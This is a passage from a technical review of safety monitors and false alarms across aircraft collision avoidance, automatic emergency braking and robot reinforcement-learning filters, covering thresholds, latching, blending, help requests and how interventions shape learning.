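LeClair and colleagues justify relaxed failure limits by comparing the backup system with what would happen without it. If it activates when 1 flight in 1,000 would otherwise hit the ground, its recovery must fail less than once in 1,000 times. If it activates later, when 1 in 10 would crash, it could be beneficial even with a much less reliable recovery, provided it still has time to work. The earlier activation would also be unnecessary 999 times in 1,000. The roadmap therefore defines a warranted activation by how little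 time remains for a normal recovery, and does not require proof that a crash would have followed.

LeClair and colleagues report few nuisance activations in 61.3 hours of flight tests of a NASA-developed system. Even if there had been none, a test that short could only rule out rates above about one per 20 hours, with 95 per cent confidence. Demonstrating a rate below one per 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a nuisance activation, and demonstrating that the system meets the en-route limit on dangerous errors would take 300,000 hours without such an error. LeClair and colleagues therefore recommend large numbers of randomised simulations.

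In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) found that the system prevented a collision in 98.5 per cent of more than 60,000 simulated conditions. They also replayed recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, totalling over 3,000 hours, and found that the system would have activated unnecessarily in over 30 per cent of them.

That is roughly 0.8 flights with a false activation per hour flown, hundreds of times the proposed limit for cruise. The comparison is not exact, because many of these activations came near airports, where aircraft have to fly close to the ground. Some occurred during touch-and-go landings or practice emergency landings, and at least one came from an error in the recorded altitude. Turning the system off near runways would prevent many of these activations but would also remove the protection there. Hook and colleagues conclude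 that this version needs further tuning.

### Harm caused by the safety system

The risk ratio combines a system's benefits and harms:

risk ratio = risk of collision with the system / risk of collision without it

A ratio of 0 means the system prevents every collision and causes none, 1 means it makes no overall difference, and anything above 1 means it makes flying more dangerous. (LeClair and colleagues' definition in words turns the fraction upside down, but their formula and interpretation follow this version.)

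The numerator of the risk ratio counts collisions outside the system's design limits, collisions it tries but fails to prevent, and collisions it causes. Suppose there would be 100 collisions without the system. With it, 5 occur outside its design limits, 8 occur despite its attempts to prevent them, and it causes 2, so the risk ratio is 15/100 = 0.15. A system that had 5 collisions outside its limits, failed to prevent 1 and caused 9 would have the same ratio.

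The two systems are equally good at reducing collisions, but the second kills more people who were in no danger. LeClair and colleagues argue that causing a collision is philosophically different from failing to prevent one, and that regulators should set a stricter limit for it, in line with the "do no harm" principle. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths would have no preference between the two systems, although the collisions caused by the second would probably damage public trust more.

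Safety systems have caused such accidents. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false sensor readings. LeClair and colleagues conclude from these crashes that engineers must show that a system prevents accidents and also look for accidents it could cause in otherwise safe flight. Winder and Kuchar looked for such accidents in their runway simulations by counting collisions that followed false alarms.

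The roadmap limits the damage from a false activation in several ways. The autopilot, which is independent of the collision system, executes only normal manoeuvres even if it receives an extreme command. The pilot can disconnect the system at once. Alerts and written procedures explain how to respond. In clear daylight, a pilot would probably notice that there was no hill ahead. In cloud, the pilot would have to check other instruments first, and there may not be time for that near the ground.

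These protections matter because the proposed limit on erroneous activations that create a collision risk is 1 in 100,000 hours en route, about the same as the whole fatal accident rate. If every such activation ended in a fatal crash, the system would roughly double that rate before counting the lives it saved. If pilots recovered from 99 in 100, it would raise the rate by about 1 per cent.

### Choosing the moment by optimisation

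ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots about nearby aircraft and advise them to climb or descend. It succeeds TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, which relies on rules written by engineers. ACAS X instead uses a table that a computer calculated in advance by comparing the consequences of alerting now with those of waiting.

The calculation treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. A state includes the difference in altitude, the speeds at which the aircraft are climbing or descending, and the time until they are closest. In simplified form, the lowest expected cost J from a state s is

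J(s) = min over a of { cost(a) + E[J(s′)] }

Here a is the advice to the pilot, and s′ and E have the same meaning as in the safety critic equation. A near collision has a large cost and an alert a small one. Reversing earlier advice has an extra cost, because telling a pilot to climb and then to descend wastes time and causes confusion. The computer works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest, so the cost of waiting at any moment includes the option of alerting later.

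Suppose a collision costs 1 and an alert costs 0.001. The system alerts when alerting now would reduce expected future costs by more than 0.001 compared with waiting. If two aircraft may be on a dangerous course, but an alert a second later would work just as well and another observation may show that they will miss each other, the system waits. It makes the same comparison for every state in the model as the robot example made for one, where waiting cost 3.22 and stopping cost 7.

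Engineers vary the penalty for alerting, simulate each resulting system on the same encounters, and plot its risk ratio against its alert rate. A high penalty gives few alerts and a risk ratio near 1. Lowering the penalty usually reduces the ratio at first, but the gains shrink, and very frequent alerts could raise it by causing collisions. One design is better than another if it has a lower risk ratio at the same alert rate, or fewer alerts at the same risk ratio. Comparing risk ratios alone could favour a system because it alerts more.

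Before ACAS X was approved, Flight Safety Foundation reported that early prototype tests aimed to avoid nuisance alerts and achieve a better risk ratio than the existing system. The result depends on how well the simulated encounters and pilot responses match real ones. If pilots react more slowly than the model assumes, the table will delay an alert that is already due.

### Automatic emergency braking

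The same choice arises with automatic emergency braking in a car, but braking can itself cause a crash if the driver behind is too close. The difficulty increases with speed. With braking at 0.9 g and no delay, the last moment to avoid a stationary car by braking comes longer before impact as speed rises, while the last moment to avoid it by steering 2 m to one side, at a sideways acceleration of 0.5 g, stays the same length of time before impact.

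| Speed | Latest time to brake | Latest time to steer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.8 s before impact | 0.9 s |
| 80 km/h | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.6 s | 0.9 s |

Above about 57 km/h, a car that relies on braking alone to avoid a crash must start braking while an attentive driver could still steer away. If the driver was about to change lanes, the braking was unnecessary, but the car cannot reliably detect that intention.

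The US safety standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127 (eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*), requires these systems to avoid contact in track tests. For example, a car must stop behind a stationary one from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h without help from the driver. The standard also includes two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car approaches a steel plate of the kind used to cover holes during roadworks, which radar may mistake for an obstacle. In the other, it drives between two stationary cars whose nearest front wheels are 4.5 m apart.

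A car fails either test if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking, enough to slow the car by almost 9 km/h every second. The tests cover two known causes of false alarms but don't measure how often false braking occurs on the road, so a car that braked without reason once in 100,000 km would very probably pass both.

Car makers asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which issued the standard, to relax the no-contact rule. NHTSA (2024) sets out their objections and the agency's replies. Toyota argued that the high test speeds would force cars to brake before anyone could know what the driver ahead intended. Volkswagen raised the same problem for pedestrians, who may step back on their own. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, calculated that one test with a hidden pedestrian required a response within 0.35 seconds. A human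 driver behind couldn't react that fast, so false braking might cause a rear-end crash.

NHTSA replied that these fears were speculative, because none of the companies had shown that false braking would become more common. But NHTSA acknowledged that it also lacked sufficient data on false braking, and its analysis assumed that the rate would stay the same as in existing cars. It relied instead on its estimate that the rule's benefits would be 17 to 21 times its costs. With that margin, a modest increase in rear-end crashes is unlikely to outweigh the benefits, but the estimate doesn't show how large the increase would be.

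Toyota and Volkswagen proposed allowing contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA calculated that this would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate ones, 3 more serious ones and 1 more death among pedestrians each year. It would also barely delay braking. With the same 0.9 g brakes, a car allowed to make contact at 10 km/h can start braking only 0.44 m later than one that must stop before contact, or 0.02 seconds later at 80 km/h. The change would mainly help cars that narrowly fail the test, such as one that touched the car ahead at about 5 km/h or less in some of NHTSA's trials.

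NHTSA handles most false braking through its power to order recalls of defective vehicles. It argues that false alarms vary too much for a fixed test, whereas an investigation can consider how a particular model behaves on the road. False braking has led to recalls before, as in 2021, when Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars whose software could cause false collision warnings or unexpected braking. The Alliance objected that it was unfair to punish manufacturers for a side effect of meeting the standard. NHTSA answered that the standard doesn't require false braking and that a manufacturer's good intentions don't exempt it from a recall.

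A recall is based on evidence from real roads, which the track tests lack, but it comes only after drivers have experienced the problem. Drivers also have less freedom than F-16 pilots to protect themselves from a system they distrust, because the standard forbids a control for turning automatic braking off, with exceptions such as police vehicles and towing. This keeps annoyed drivers from disabling protection for pedestrians, but it also makes the manufacturer more responsible for avoiding false alarms.

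According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to fit some form of automatic braking to nearly all new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. The federal standard is stricter. In 2024 NHTSA considered it achievable by September 2029, noting that the share of tested models that avoided a stationary target in every run at 70 km/h had risen from 10 to 56 per cent in one model year.

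On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major manufacturers from 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 date remains in force unless the agency adopts the proposal, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents the extension as settled. Tests of 2025 models showed difficulty at high speeds and in poor light, so NHTSA now believes the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. In the proposal, NHTSA also asks the public and manufacturers for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops, which neither side had supplied in 2024.

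## What does a false alarm cost the task, and can a gentler response reduce it?

The effect of a false alarm on task performance is easier to measure on a robot or in simulation than on public roads, because engineers can run the same task with and without the monitor and compare the results.

### Lost time, wear and attention

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports how much a safety monitor slowed a simulated delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. The monitor switched from a learned controller to a simpler one, with a top speed of 0.5 m/s, near the edge of the region from which the simpler controller could reliably steer back. On a gently curving path, the monitor made almost no difference to speed. On a square track with sharp corners, it cut the average from 0.730 to 0.492 m/s, which would lengthen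 a 70 m run from about 96 seconds to 142. Without the monitor, however, the robot strayed as far as 1.375 m from the path, so some of the slowdown made it safer. The drop in average speed combines the effects of false alarms with those of necessary interventions.

An alarm can also keep the robot from finishing its task. Researchers measure this by counting safe timeouts, which are runs that reach the time limit without a violation.

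Rapid switching between two controllers, known as chatter, can wear out motors, interrupt other components and jolt passengers. Hobbs and colleagues suggest comparing filters by how long the backup is in control and how much the filter changes the commands. Neither figure captures chatter, as a count of switches would. For example, a hundred takeovers of a tenth of a second each add up to the same time as one takeover of ten seconds.

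When the response is to call a person, a false alarm takes up that person's attention. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, asked 20 people to supervise a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they also checked the objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot never called for help. In another, it called whenever it had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, it followed a rule learned from simulated missions and tended to call when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help.

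| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Multiplying the averages gives roughly nine unhelpful alerts per session under the fixed rule and four under the learned one. Helpful alerts also fell, from about eight to seven. Workload was highest with no alerts, because people had to watch the robot constantly, so a supervisor can be better off with alerts even if a few are false. Trust in the robot didn't differ significantly between the sessions.

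An alert counted as successful if the person intervened and the robot then made progress, but the robot might have made that progress without help. To check this, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help, and found that help added 7.7 m² of explored area on average.

### Searching for a nearby safe plan

A system can look for a safe plan close to the robot's original one instead of handing over control. Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Triggered Search*, built such a system on a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after a given series of actions. They added only a small network called a risk head and didn't train the world model or the task policy any further.

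The task policy takes a camera image and a picture of the goal and proposes a plan, normally of 25 steps. The world model predicts the state at every fifth step of the plan, and the risk head scores each prediction. If no score exceeds the threshold, the robot starts on the plan unchanged. Otherwise the system tries 128 variations of the plan, narrows its search around the best ones, and repeats this twice more. It keeps the variations that pass the same risk test and picks the one closest to the original. If none passes, the robot stops or takes a low-risk plan, depending on how the designer configured it.

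The risk head needs the predicted states because all the candidate plans start from the same image, so it can't rank them from the image alone (an AUROC of 0.5). Adding the planned actions raised the AUROC only to 0.55 and 0.53 in the two tasks tested, while the predicted states raised it to 0.79 in both.

Because the same test triggers the alarm and governs the choice of plan, the system can skip the search when a plan passes. The search would only return that plan, since it is at zero distance from itself. In 1,968 pairs of runs, the robot took the same actions whether the system searched at every decision or only after an alarm. Skipping searches reduced computing time by 18 to 70 per cent. The monitor therefore has almost no effect on the task unless it raises an alarm, so any lost progress comes from the alarms.

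Deng and colleagues also built a comparison method based on Recovery RL. When an alarm is raised, it takes the plan with the lowest total risk, however far that plan is from the original, which is close to a full takeover. In TwoRoom, an agent moves between two rooms, and in Reacher, a jointed arm has to avoid a forbidden zone.

| Task | Response to an alarm | Reached the goal | Violated a constraint | Reached the goal safely |
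|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | None | 93.5% | 21.5% | 75.5% |
| TwoRoom | Lowest-risk plan | 75.5% | 2.0% | 74.7% |
| TwoRoom | Closest safe plan | 89.0% | 2.3% | 88.2% |
| Reacher | None | 81.5% | 84.5% | 8.5% |
| Reacher | Lowest-risk plan | 68.2% | 22.0% | 50.5% |
| Reacher | Closest safe plan | 79.7% | 37.8% | 50.2% |

In TwoRoom, the smaller change was almost as safe as the takeover and finished far more often. In Reacher, the takeover prevented more violations, but the smaller change reached the goal more often, and the two tied on safe arrivals. The test conditions were not quite equal, because the two methods replanned at different intervals and Risk-Triggered Search could search only four times per run. With equal intervals and no search limit, Risk-Triggered Search arrived safely in 83.7 per cent of runs in TwoRoom and 47.2 per cent in Reacher.

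In a set of unfamiliar mazes, safe arrivals rose from 50.0 to 77.3 per cent, compared with 58.1 per cent for the lowest-risk plan. They hardly changed in two tasks where a robot had to move a block past a hazard, rising from 97.5 to 97.9 per cent in one and from 75.62 to 75.66 per cent in the other.

A safe timeout and a collision count equally against the safe-arrival rate. In the mazes, allowing searches at only half of the decisions raised safe arrivals from 75.8 to 83.9 per cent but also raised violations from 9.1 to 15.9 per cent, so safe timeouts must have fallen from about 15 per cent to almost none. If a violation is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a timeout, the version with fewer safe arrivals is better.

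### A more sensitive threshold on PushT

The search helped least on PushT, a task in which a robot has to push a T-shaped block to a target while keeping both the block and the pusher out of a circular hazard. Deng and colleagues suspected the threshold was the reason, so they reset it using 128 recorded episodes and tested it on 128 others, with three random seeds for each.

| | No filter | Original threshold | Recalibrated threshold |
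|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plans detected | None | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Safe plans rejected | None | 3 of 246 | 18 of 246 |
| Decisions to stay still | Not given | 4 | 39 |
| Runs with a violation | 10.16% | 10.68% | 8.85% |
| Safe timeouts | 6.25% | 6.51% | 9.90% |
| Safe arrivals | 83.59% | 82.81% | 81.25% |

The new threshold detected more danger, but six of every seven alarms in the plan-level test were false. Over the 384 runs, it resulted in 7 fewer violations and 13 more safe timeouts. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a violation is at least twice as bad as a timeout, as it would be if the hazard could hurt someone. The number of safe arrivals was highest with no filter.

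The test included only five dangerous plans. Detecting three of them is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, so the test measures the downside of the lower threshold much better than its benefit. The change in safe arrivals could also be due to chance.

Some false alarms were caused by planned steps that the robot would never have taken. In one run of the other block task, the original plan would have reached the goal safely in four steps, but the risk head rejected it because of steps near the end of the plan, after the goal. Staying still passed the test, so the robot stayed still until its 50 steps ran out. A monitor that ignored steps after the goal would have avoided this.

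### Why the smallest change can be a full stop

Many filters, including those based on control barrier functions, choose the safe action closest to the one the task policy proposed. Deng and colleagues show with a short calculation that this can bring a robot to a standstill, even though it seems like the least intrusive response.

Suppose a robot is right in front of a flat wall and the task policy proposes moving straight into it at speed v. A safe action can't have any component towards the wall. The robot could stop, or it could move along the wall at some speed w. The squared distance between the proposed action and the sideways one is

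v² + w²

which is smallest when w is zero. Stopping is therefore the smallest change. At the next step the policy proposes the same action, the filter stops the robot again, and the task never finishes.

The remedy is to add a penalty for changing the robot's speed:

v² + w² + (w − v)² = 2(w − v/2)² + 1.5v²

This cost is smallest when w is v/2, where it equals 1.5v². A full stop now has a cost of 2v², so the filter selects motion along the wall at half speed. The original plan still has a cost of zero, so the system can skip the search when that plan is safe.

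The head-on approach is the worst case. If the proposed action already has a sideways component, the closest safe action keeps it, and the robot slides along the wall. The formula also doesn't favor left or right, so the robot can't use it to find the way out of a dead end.

In the mazes, the speed penalty reduced decisions to stay still from 2.1 to 0.7 per run. Safe arrivals rose from 72.1 to 75.8 per cent, but violations also rose, from 7.6 to 9.1 per cent, perhaps because a moving robot can hit something. In TwoRoom and Reacher, the penalty made almost no difference to safe arrivals.

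### Blending with a safe action

A filter can also mix the two controllers' actions in proportion to the danger. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* presents a method called AutoSafe, which executes

(1 − λ) × task action + λ × safe action

where λ rises from 0 well inside the safe region to 1 at its boundary. If m is the safety margin, scaled to run from 1 down to 0, then

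λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

The agent learns the value of p, which controls how late and how sharply the safe action comes in.

| Margin left | Share of safe action, p = 1 | Share of safe action, p = 5 | Share of safe action, p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 38% | 8% | 1% |
| 10% | 85% | 60% | 37% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With p = 5, an alarm at half the margin moves the action only 8 per cent of the way towards the safe one, whether the alarm is false or correct. Blending therefore relies on the danger building up gradually. If the monitor detects an imminent violation, AutoSafe executes the safe action alone.

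A mixture of two safe actions isn't necessarily safe. If the task policy would pass an obstacle on the left and the safe policy would pass it on the right, an equal mixture drives straight into it. AutoSafe's formula guarantees only that the mixture stays within the machine's physical limits. Protection therefore depends on the final switch to the safe action, which works only if there is still enough room to avoid the obstacle.

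The tests compared blending against full takeover and against a barrier filter that makes the smallest change. Each cell gives the return, then the number of violations.

| Task | Full takeover | Smallest change | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 384.5, 0 | 448.2, 43.8 | 477.7, 0 |
| Controlling blood glucose | −124.0, 0 | −143.4, 13.4 | −131.2, 0 |
| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 17.5, 50.0 | 132.4, 876.6 | 740.8, 0 |
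| Walking on rough ground | 1,880.5, 0.2 | 12.9, 17,502 | 2,015.2, 0 |

Blending had no violations and the highest return in three of the four tasks, though in the walking task its lead over full takeover was well within the variation between runs. A valid barrier function would have prevented violations, so the results in the middle column probably reflect barriers that didn't fit the tasks. The agents were learning throughout, so the returns reflect both how much each response directly reduced reward and how it affected learning. Blending still needs a good safe policy, and according to the paper, an inaccurate or overcautious model can limit what the agent achieves.

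### When to hand control back

How much an alarm disrupts the task also depends on how long the intervention lasts. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the alarm condition clears, from latched ones, which wait for a separate release condition. Auto GCAS is latched and holds its recovery until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

An unlatched system is prone to chatter, or rapid switching between controllers. If the threshold is 0.30 and a noisy risk score hovers between 0.29 and 0.31, the system may switch at almost every reading. Hysteresis prevents this by using a lower threshold for release than for the alarm. If the alarm sounds at 0.30 and control returns only below 0.20, small fluctuations no longer cause repeated switching.

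*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) applies this to a controller whose danger measure grows with the square of the distance from a stable point. The backup returns control only when the measure falls below a fraction α of its limit. With α at 0.5, the machine has to come back to within about 71 per cent of the limiting distance.

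Hysteresis also sets a minimum time between switches if there is a limit on how fast the score can change. If the thresholds are 0.10 apart and the score changes by at most 0.5 per second, switches are at least 0.2 seconds apart. This minimum matters because alternating too quickly between two controllers can make the system unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves a general result of this kind about the time between switches and uses it to show that the switching system stays stable.

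Jäger and colleagues impose the minimum time directly. After every alarm, the backup controller keeps control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest it took to bring the robot back to its path in simulations from thousands of starting states. At 0.5 m/s the robot covers about 6 m in that time, most of one side of the square track. They cite this long hold as one reason for the lost speed.

A latch therefore makes interventions fewer but longer, so each false alarm slows the task for longer. If a false alarm came once a minute, a hold of 12.45 seconds would put the slow controller in charge for about a fifth of the time. Releasing control once the robot has returned to the path would usually be quicker, but the system would then have to measure the recovery reliably.

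### Mild responses to early alarms

A designer can also set two thresholds, with a gentle response at the lower one and a strong response at the higher one. In the robot example, an injury costs 1,000, and a stop costs 5 and prevents 80 per cent of injuries, so the expected-cost rule puts the stopping threshold at 0.00625. Suppose the robot can also slow down, which costs 0.5 and prevents 30 per cent of injuries.

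Slowing down is worthwhile once the risk exceeds 0.5/300, or about 0.0017. Stopping costs another 4.5 and prevents a further 50 per cent of injuries, so it becomes better than slowing down once the risk exceeds 4.5/500, or 0.009. With the option to slow down, the robot can react at about a quarter of the old threshold. It also stops less often, because it now slows down in some cases where it used to stop.

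The F-16 that saved its unconscious pilot worked in stages too. A spoken altitude warning came just above 11,000 feet, and the automatic recovery began at about 9,000. AutoSafe similarly starts with blending and takes over fully at the boundary.

An earlier alarm is useful only if it leads to a different action. In the PushT study, Deng and colleagues lowered the threshold that starts a search but left the test for accepting a plan unchanged. This caused 24 extra searches, and every one returned the original plan.

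### Calling a person

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated agents to ask for a reset when they were permanently stuck, for example after dropping a mug out of reach. A classifier estimates the chance that the current state is reversible, and the agent asks for a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5. In two object-handling tasks, the agents asked for 80 and 124 resets, about one every 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many.

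The person also has to label past states as reversible or not, but only a few need labels. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the system can ask about the midpoint of a run, discard the half that the answer settles, and repeat. A run of 100,000 steps needs about 17 answers.

These calls come after the mug has fallen, so they save training time but don't prevent the accident. Xie and colleagues warn that the classifier may wrongly judge a state reversible if the agent has not encountered that kind of problem before. The agent would then stay stuck without calling for help.

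To prevent mistakes, a supervisor has to know in advance which moments matter. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) defines the criticality of a moment as the reward an agent would lose, on average, if its next n actions were random. In the video game Pong, a few random actions hardly matter while the ball is far from the paddle, but they can lose the point when it is close. The safety margin is the largest number of random actions that keeps the expected loss within a chosen limit.

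Measuring criticality directly requires simulating the future many times, which is too slow for live use. Grushin and colleagues therefore used a quick substitute, such as the gap between the log probabilities that the policy gives to its most and least likely actions. They compared the substitute with true criticality at 1,000 sampled moments to set margins that should hold about 95 per cent of the time. When the substitute often misses critical moments, the margins become too small and safe situations look dangerous.

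For one agent playing Beamrider, a shooting game, 47 per cent of losses occurred in the 5 per cent of moments with the lowest safety margins. That is more than nine times what a random 5 per cent would contain. The paper suggests that supervising those moments could prevent almost half of the losses, but no supervisor took part in the tests. A person might not react in time, or might not play any better than the agent.

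Criticality measures how bad a mistake would be, not how likely the agent is to make one. A good driver in fast traffic has a small safety margin but may need no help. True criticality is still a better trigger than a forecast of failure in one respect. Once a loss is unavoidable, random actions do no worse than the agent's own, so criticality falls to zero and the supervisor isn't called when nothing can be done. The quick substitute for criticality may not fall to zero in these cases.

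### Limited requests for help

If a person can answer only a limited number of calls, the agent has to choose which to make. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) derives the best rule for a system that may consult an expert in a fixed share of cases. With a limit of 10 per cent, the system should ask in the tenth of cases where the expert's input is expected to reduce its error most. These aren't always the cases where it is least certain. Asking gains 19 percentage points if help would cut the failure rate from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, but only 5 if help would cut it from 50 per cent to 45 per cent.

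The rule fixes the share of cases that lead to a call and sets the threshold to match. On an unusually dangerous day, more than a tenth of cases may warrant a call, and the limit would exclude some of them.

*Learning to Trust* (2025) describes two ways to build a limit on requests into an agent's planning. The designer can penalize each request, so that the agent asks only when the answer is worth the penalty. Alternatively, the designer can allow a fixed number of requests and include the remaining count in the state, so that the agent can save its last request for a harder moment.

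Earlier methods for learning from an expert, such as SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, ask for help when the current state shows signs of trouble. ThriftyDAgger also aims for a set number of interventions. *When and What to Teach* (2026) adds an estimate, based on past outcomes, of whether the teacher could solve the current failure. The robot in the study by Jiang and colleagues similarly learned to prefer calls that were likely to help.

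A hard limit is risky if it covers safety checks as well as optional questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits only an agent's optional questions, so a required confirmation before a consequential action doesn't count towards the total. Risk-Triggered Search made no such exception in TwoRoom and Reacher. After its fourth search, the robot followed the unfiltered policy for the rest of the run, whatever the risk score.

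## How do interventions change what the agent learns?

If the agent is still learning, an intervention affects the current run and also enters the training data, so it can change what the agent does in later runs. After training, an intervention affects only the run in which it happens.

Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. When a monitor can replace actions, as Thananjeyan and colleagues point out, the task policy learns in an environment with a different transition rule, P′:

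- P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if r(s, a) ≤ ε;
- P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, b) if r(s, a) > ε.

Here r is the risk score, ε is the threshold and b is the backup policy's action. The reward changes in the same way, because the agent receives the reward for b. If the backup policy pulls the gripper back whenever the task policy proposes a hard push, a hard push in this environment moves the gripper backwards.

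A fixed monitor always applies the same rule, so the agent faces an ordinary learning problem. In Recovery RL, the safety critic and recovery policy keep learning, so the rule changes while the task policy is learning it. Suppose the task policy has learned that hard pushes are harmless because the monitor always replaced them. If the critic's score for a hard push then drops below the threshold, the agent executes the next one and topples a block. The task policy also trains on stored transitions, some of which reflect an earlier version of the monitor. Freezing the monitor avoids both problems, and in the Object Extraction task it reduced performance relatively little.

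### Which action to record

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a corner. It can slow down, which leads to a return of 6, or cut the corner at speed, which would drive it into a shelf. The robot has learned on straight corridors that going fast leads to higher returns, so it estimates a return of 8 for cutting the corner. It proposes to do so, the monitor raises an alarm, and the backup policy steers it clear of the shelf. The robot goes on to earn a return of 5. What it learns depends on whether the training record pairs this good result with the dangerous action the robot proposed or with the backup policy's swerve.

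If the record contains the executed action, the robot correctly learns that swerving is worth 5, but its estimate for cutting the corner stays at 8. It therefore proposes cutting every corner, and the backup has to intervene every time. If the record contains the proposed action, the estimate for cutting the corner falls to 5 and the robot learns to slow down. This record is accurate only while the monitor is running, because without it cutting the corner causes a crash.

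Crediting the return to the agent's proposed action works less well if the backup that overrides it is too good. If the backup's swerve saves time and leads to a return of 7, the robot learns to cut corners and rely on the backup to rescue it. A penalty of 2 for triggering the monitor prevents this.

| Training record | Estimate for cutting the corner if the swerve earns 5 | If the swerve earns 7 |
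|---|---|---|
| Executed action | 8, so it keeps cutting | 8, so it keeps cutting |
| Proposed action | 5, so it slows down | 7, so it keeps cutting |
| Proposed action, with a penalty of 2 | 3, so it slows down | 5, so it slows down |

Recovery RL records the proposed action, a practice its designers call relabelling. When Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the task policy on executed actions instead, it rarely completed Object Extraction. They tested this on only one task, but the same explanation applies to others, because a policy that isn't trained on the results of its proposed actions gets no signal to change them.

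### Penalties for triggering the monitor

A penalty for triggering the monitor is hard to set, as is a penalty for violations. Suppose the monitor also raises false alarms on half of the robot's slow approaches, without changing their return. If a swerve is worth 7 and abandoning the delivery is worth 3, cutting the corner remains the best choice when the penalty is below 2, and the robot abandons the delivery when the penalty is above 6. The designer has to find a value in between without knowing any of these numbers in advance.

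In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) penalized a simulated robot for each safety intervention as it learned to reach the right button among moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 didn't affect how often the robot triggered its emergency controller. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot learned to put avoiding interventions ahead of everything else, and its task performance collapsed.

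They instead checked each proposed action in advance and changed it if it might lead to an emergency stop. One version tried random alternatives until one passed the check, and the other moved the robot's target to a nearby safe point. In a simulated task where a robot arm reached for a target near a moving person, emergency interventions fell from 2.5 per cent of steps to about 0.25 per cent. Random replacement didn't reduce performance in this task, and moving the target reduced it slightly. In the navigation tasks, random replacement often failed to find a safe alternative, and moving the target worked better.

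These figures count only emergency interventions, not the gentler ones that change an action in advance. The tenfold reduction therefore doesn't mean the policy proposed a tenth as many dangerous actions.

A penalty can also grow with the size of the correction. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, explain why this helps when a filter moves each unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Suppose the highest safe speed is 2 and the best speed is 1.5. The filter turns proposals of 3 and 10 into the same speed, 2, with the same reward, an effect they call action aliasing. A policy that proposes 10 would get the same reward for 9 or 11, so the reward doesn't indicate which way to adjust. A penalty proportional to the squared correction is 64 times as large at 10 as at 3, which steers the policy back towards the safe range.

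They tested such penalties in four simulated tasks. With the A2C learning algorithm, the penalty clearly improved results in balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, and slightly improved them in managing a building's energy use. It slightly worsened results in navigation, where the best route passes close to obstacles. In the pendulum task, too large a penalty could make results much worse with some algorithms, so designers have to tune it.

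Another option is to build the filter into the policy, so that training can calculate how the filter will change each proposed action. For deterministic policies, this often worked worse than treating the filter as part of the environment. With an added correction for aliasing, it did as well or better, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

AutoSafe blends the task policy's proposed action with a safe action. This avoids aliasing until the safe action takes over completely, because different proposals still lead to different actions. Blending also reduces exploration near danger. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* shows that an equal mixture of the two actions halves the spread of the task policy's random variation.

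### False alarms that nobody corrects

When a monitor blocks a safe action, it prevents the agent from collecting evidence that the action was safe. Suppose a building has 100 corridors, each with a 5 per cent chance of an accident per pass. A monitor estimates each corridor's risk as the share of past passes that ended in an accident, and blocks the corridor if this exceeds 30 per cent. The monitor starts with two recorded passes per corridor.

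In about ten corridors, at least one of those two passes ends in an accident, so the monitor blocks them at once. Another four or five have an accident on the third pass, which raises their estimated risk to 33 per cent. The monitor eventually blocks about 15 corridors, all as safe as the rest. Their estimates never change, because nothing passes through them again.

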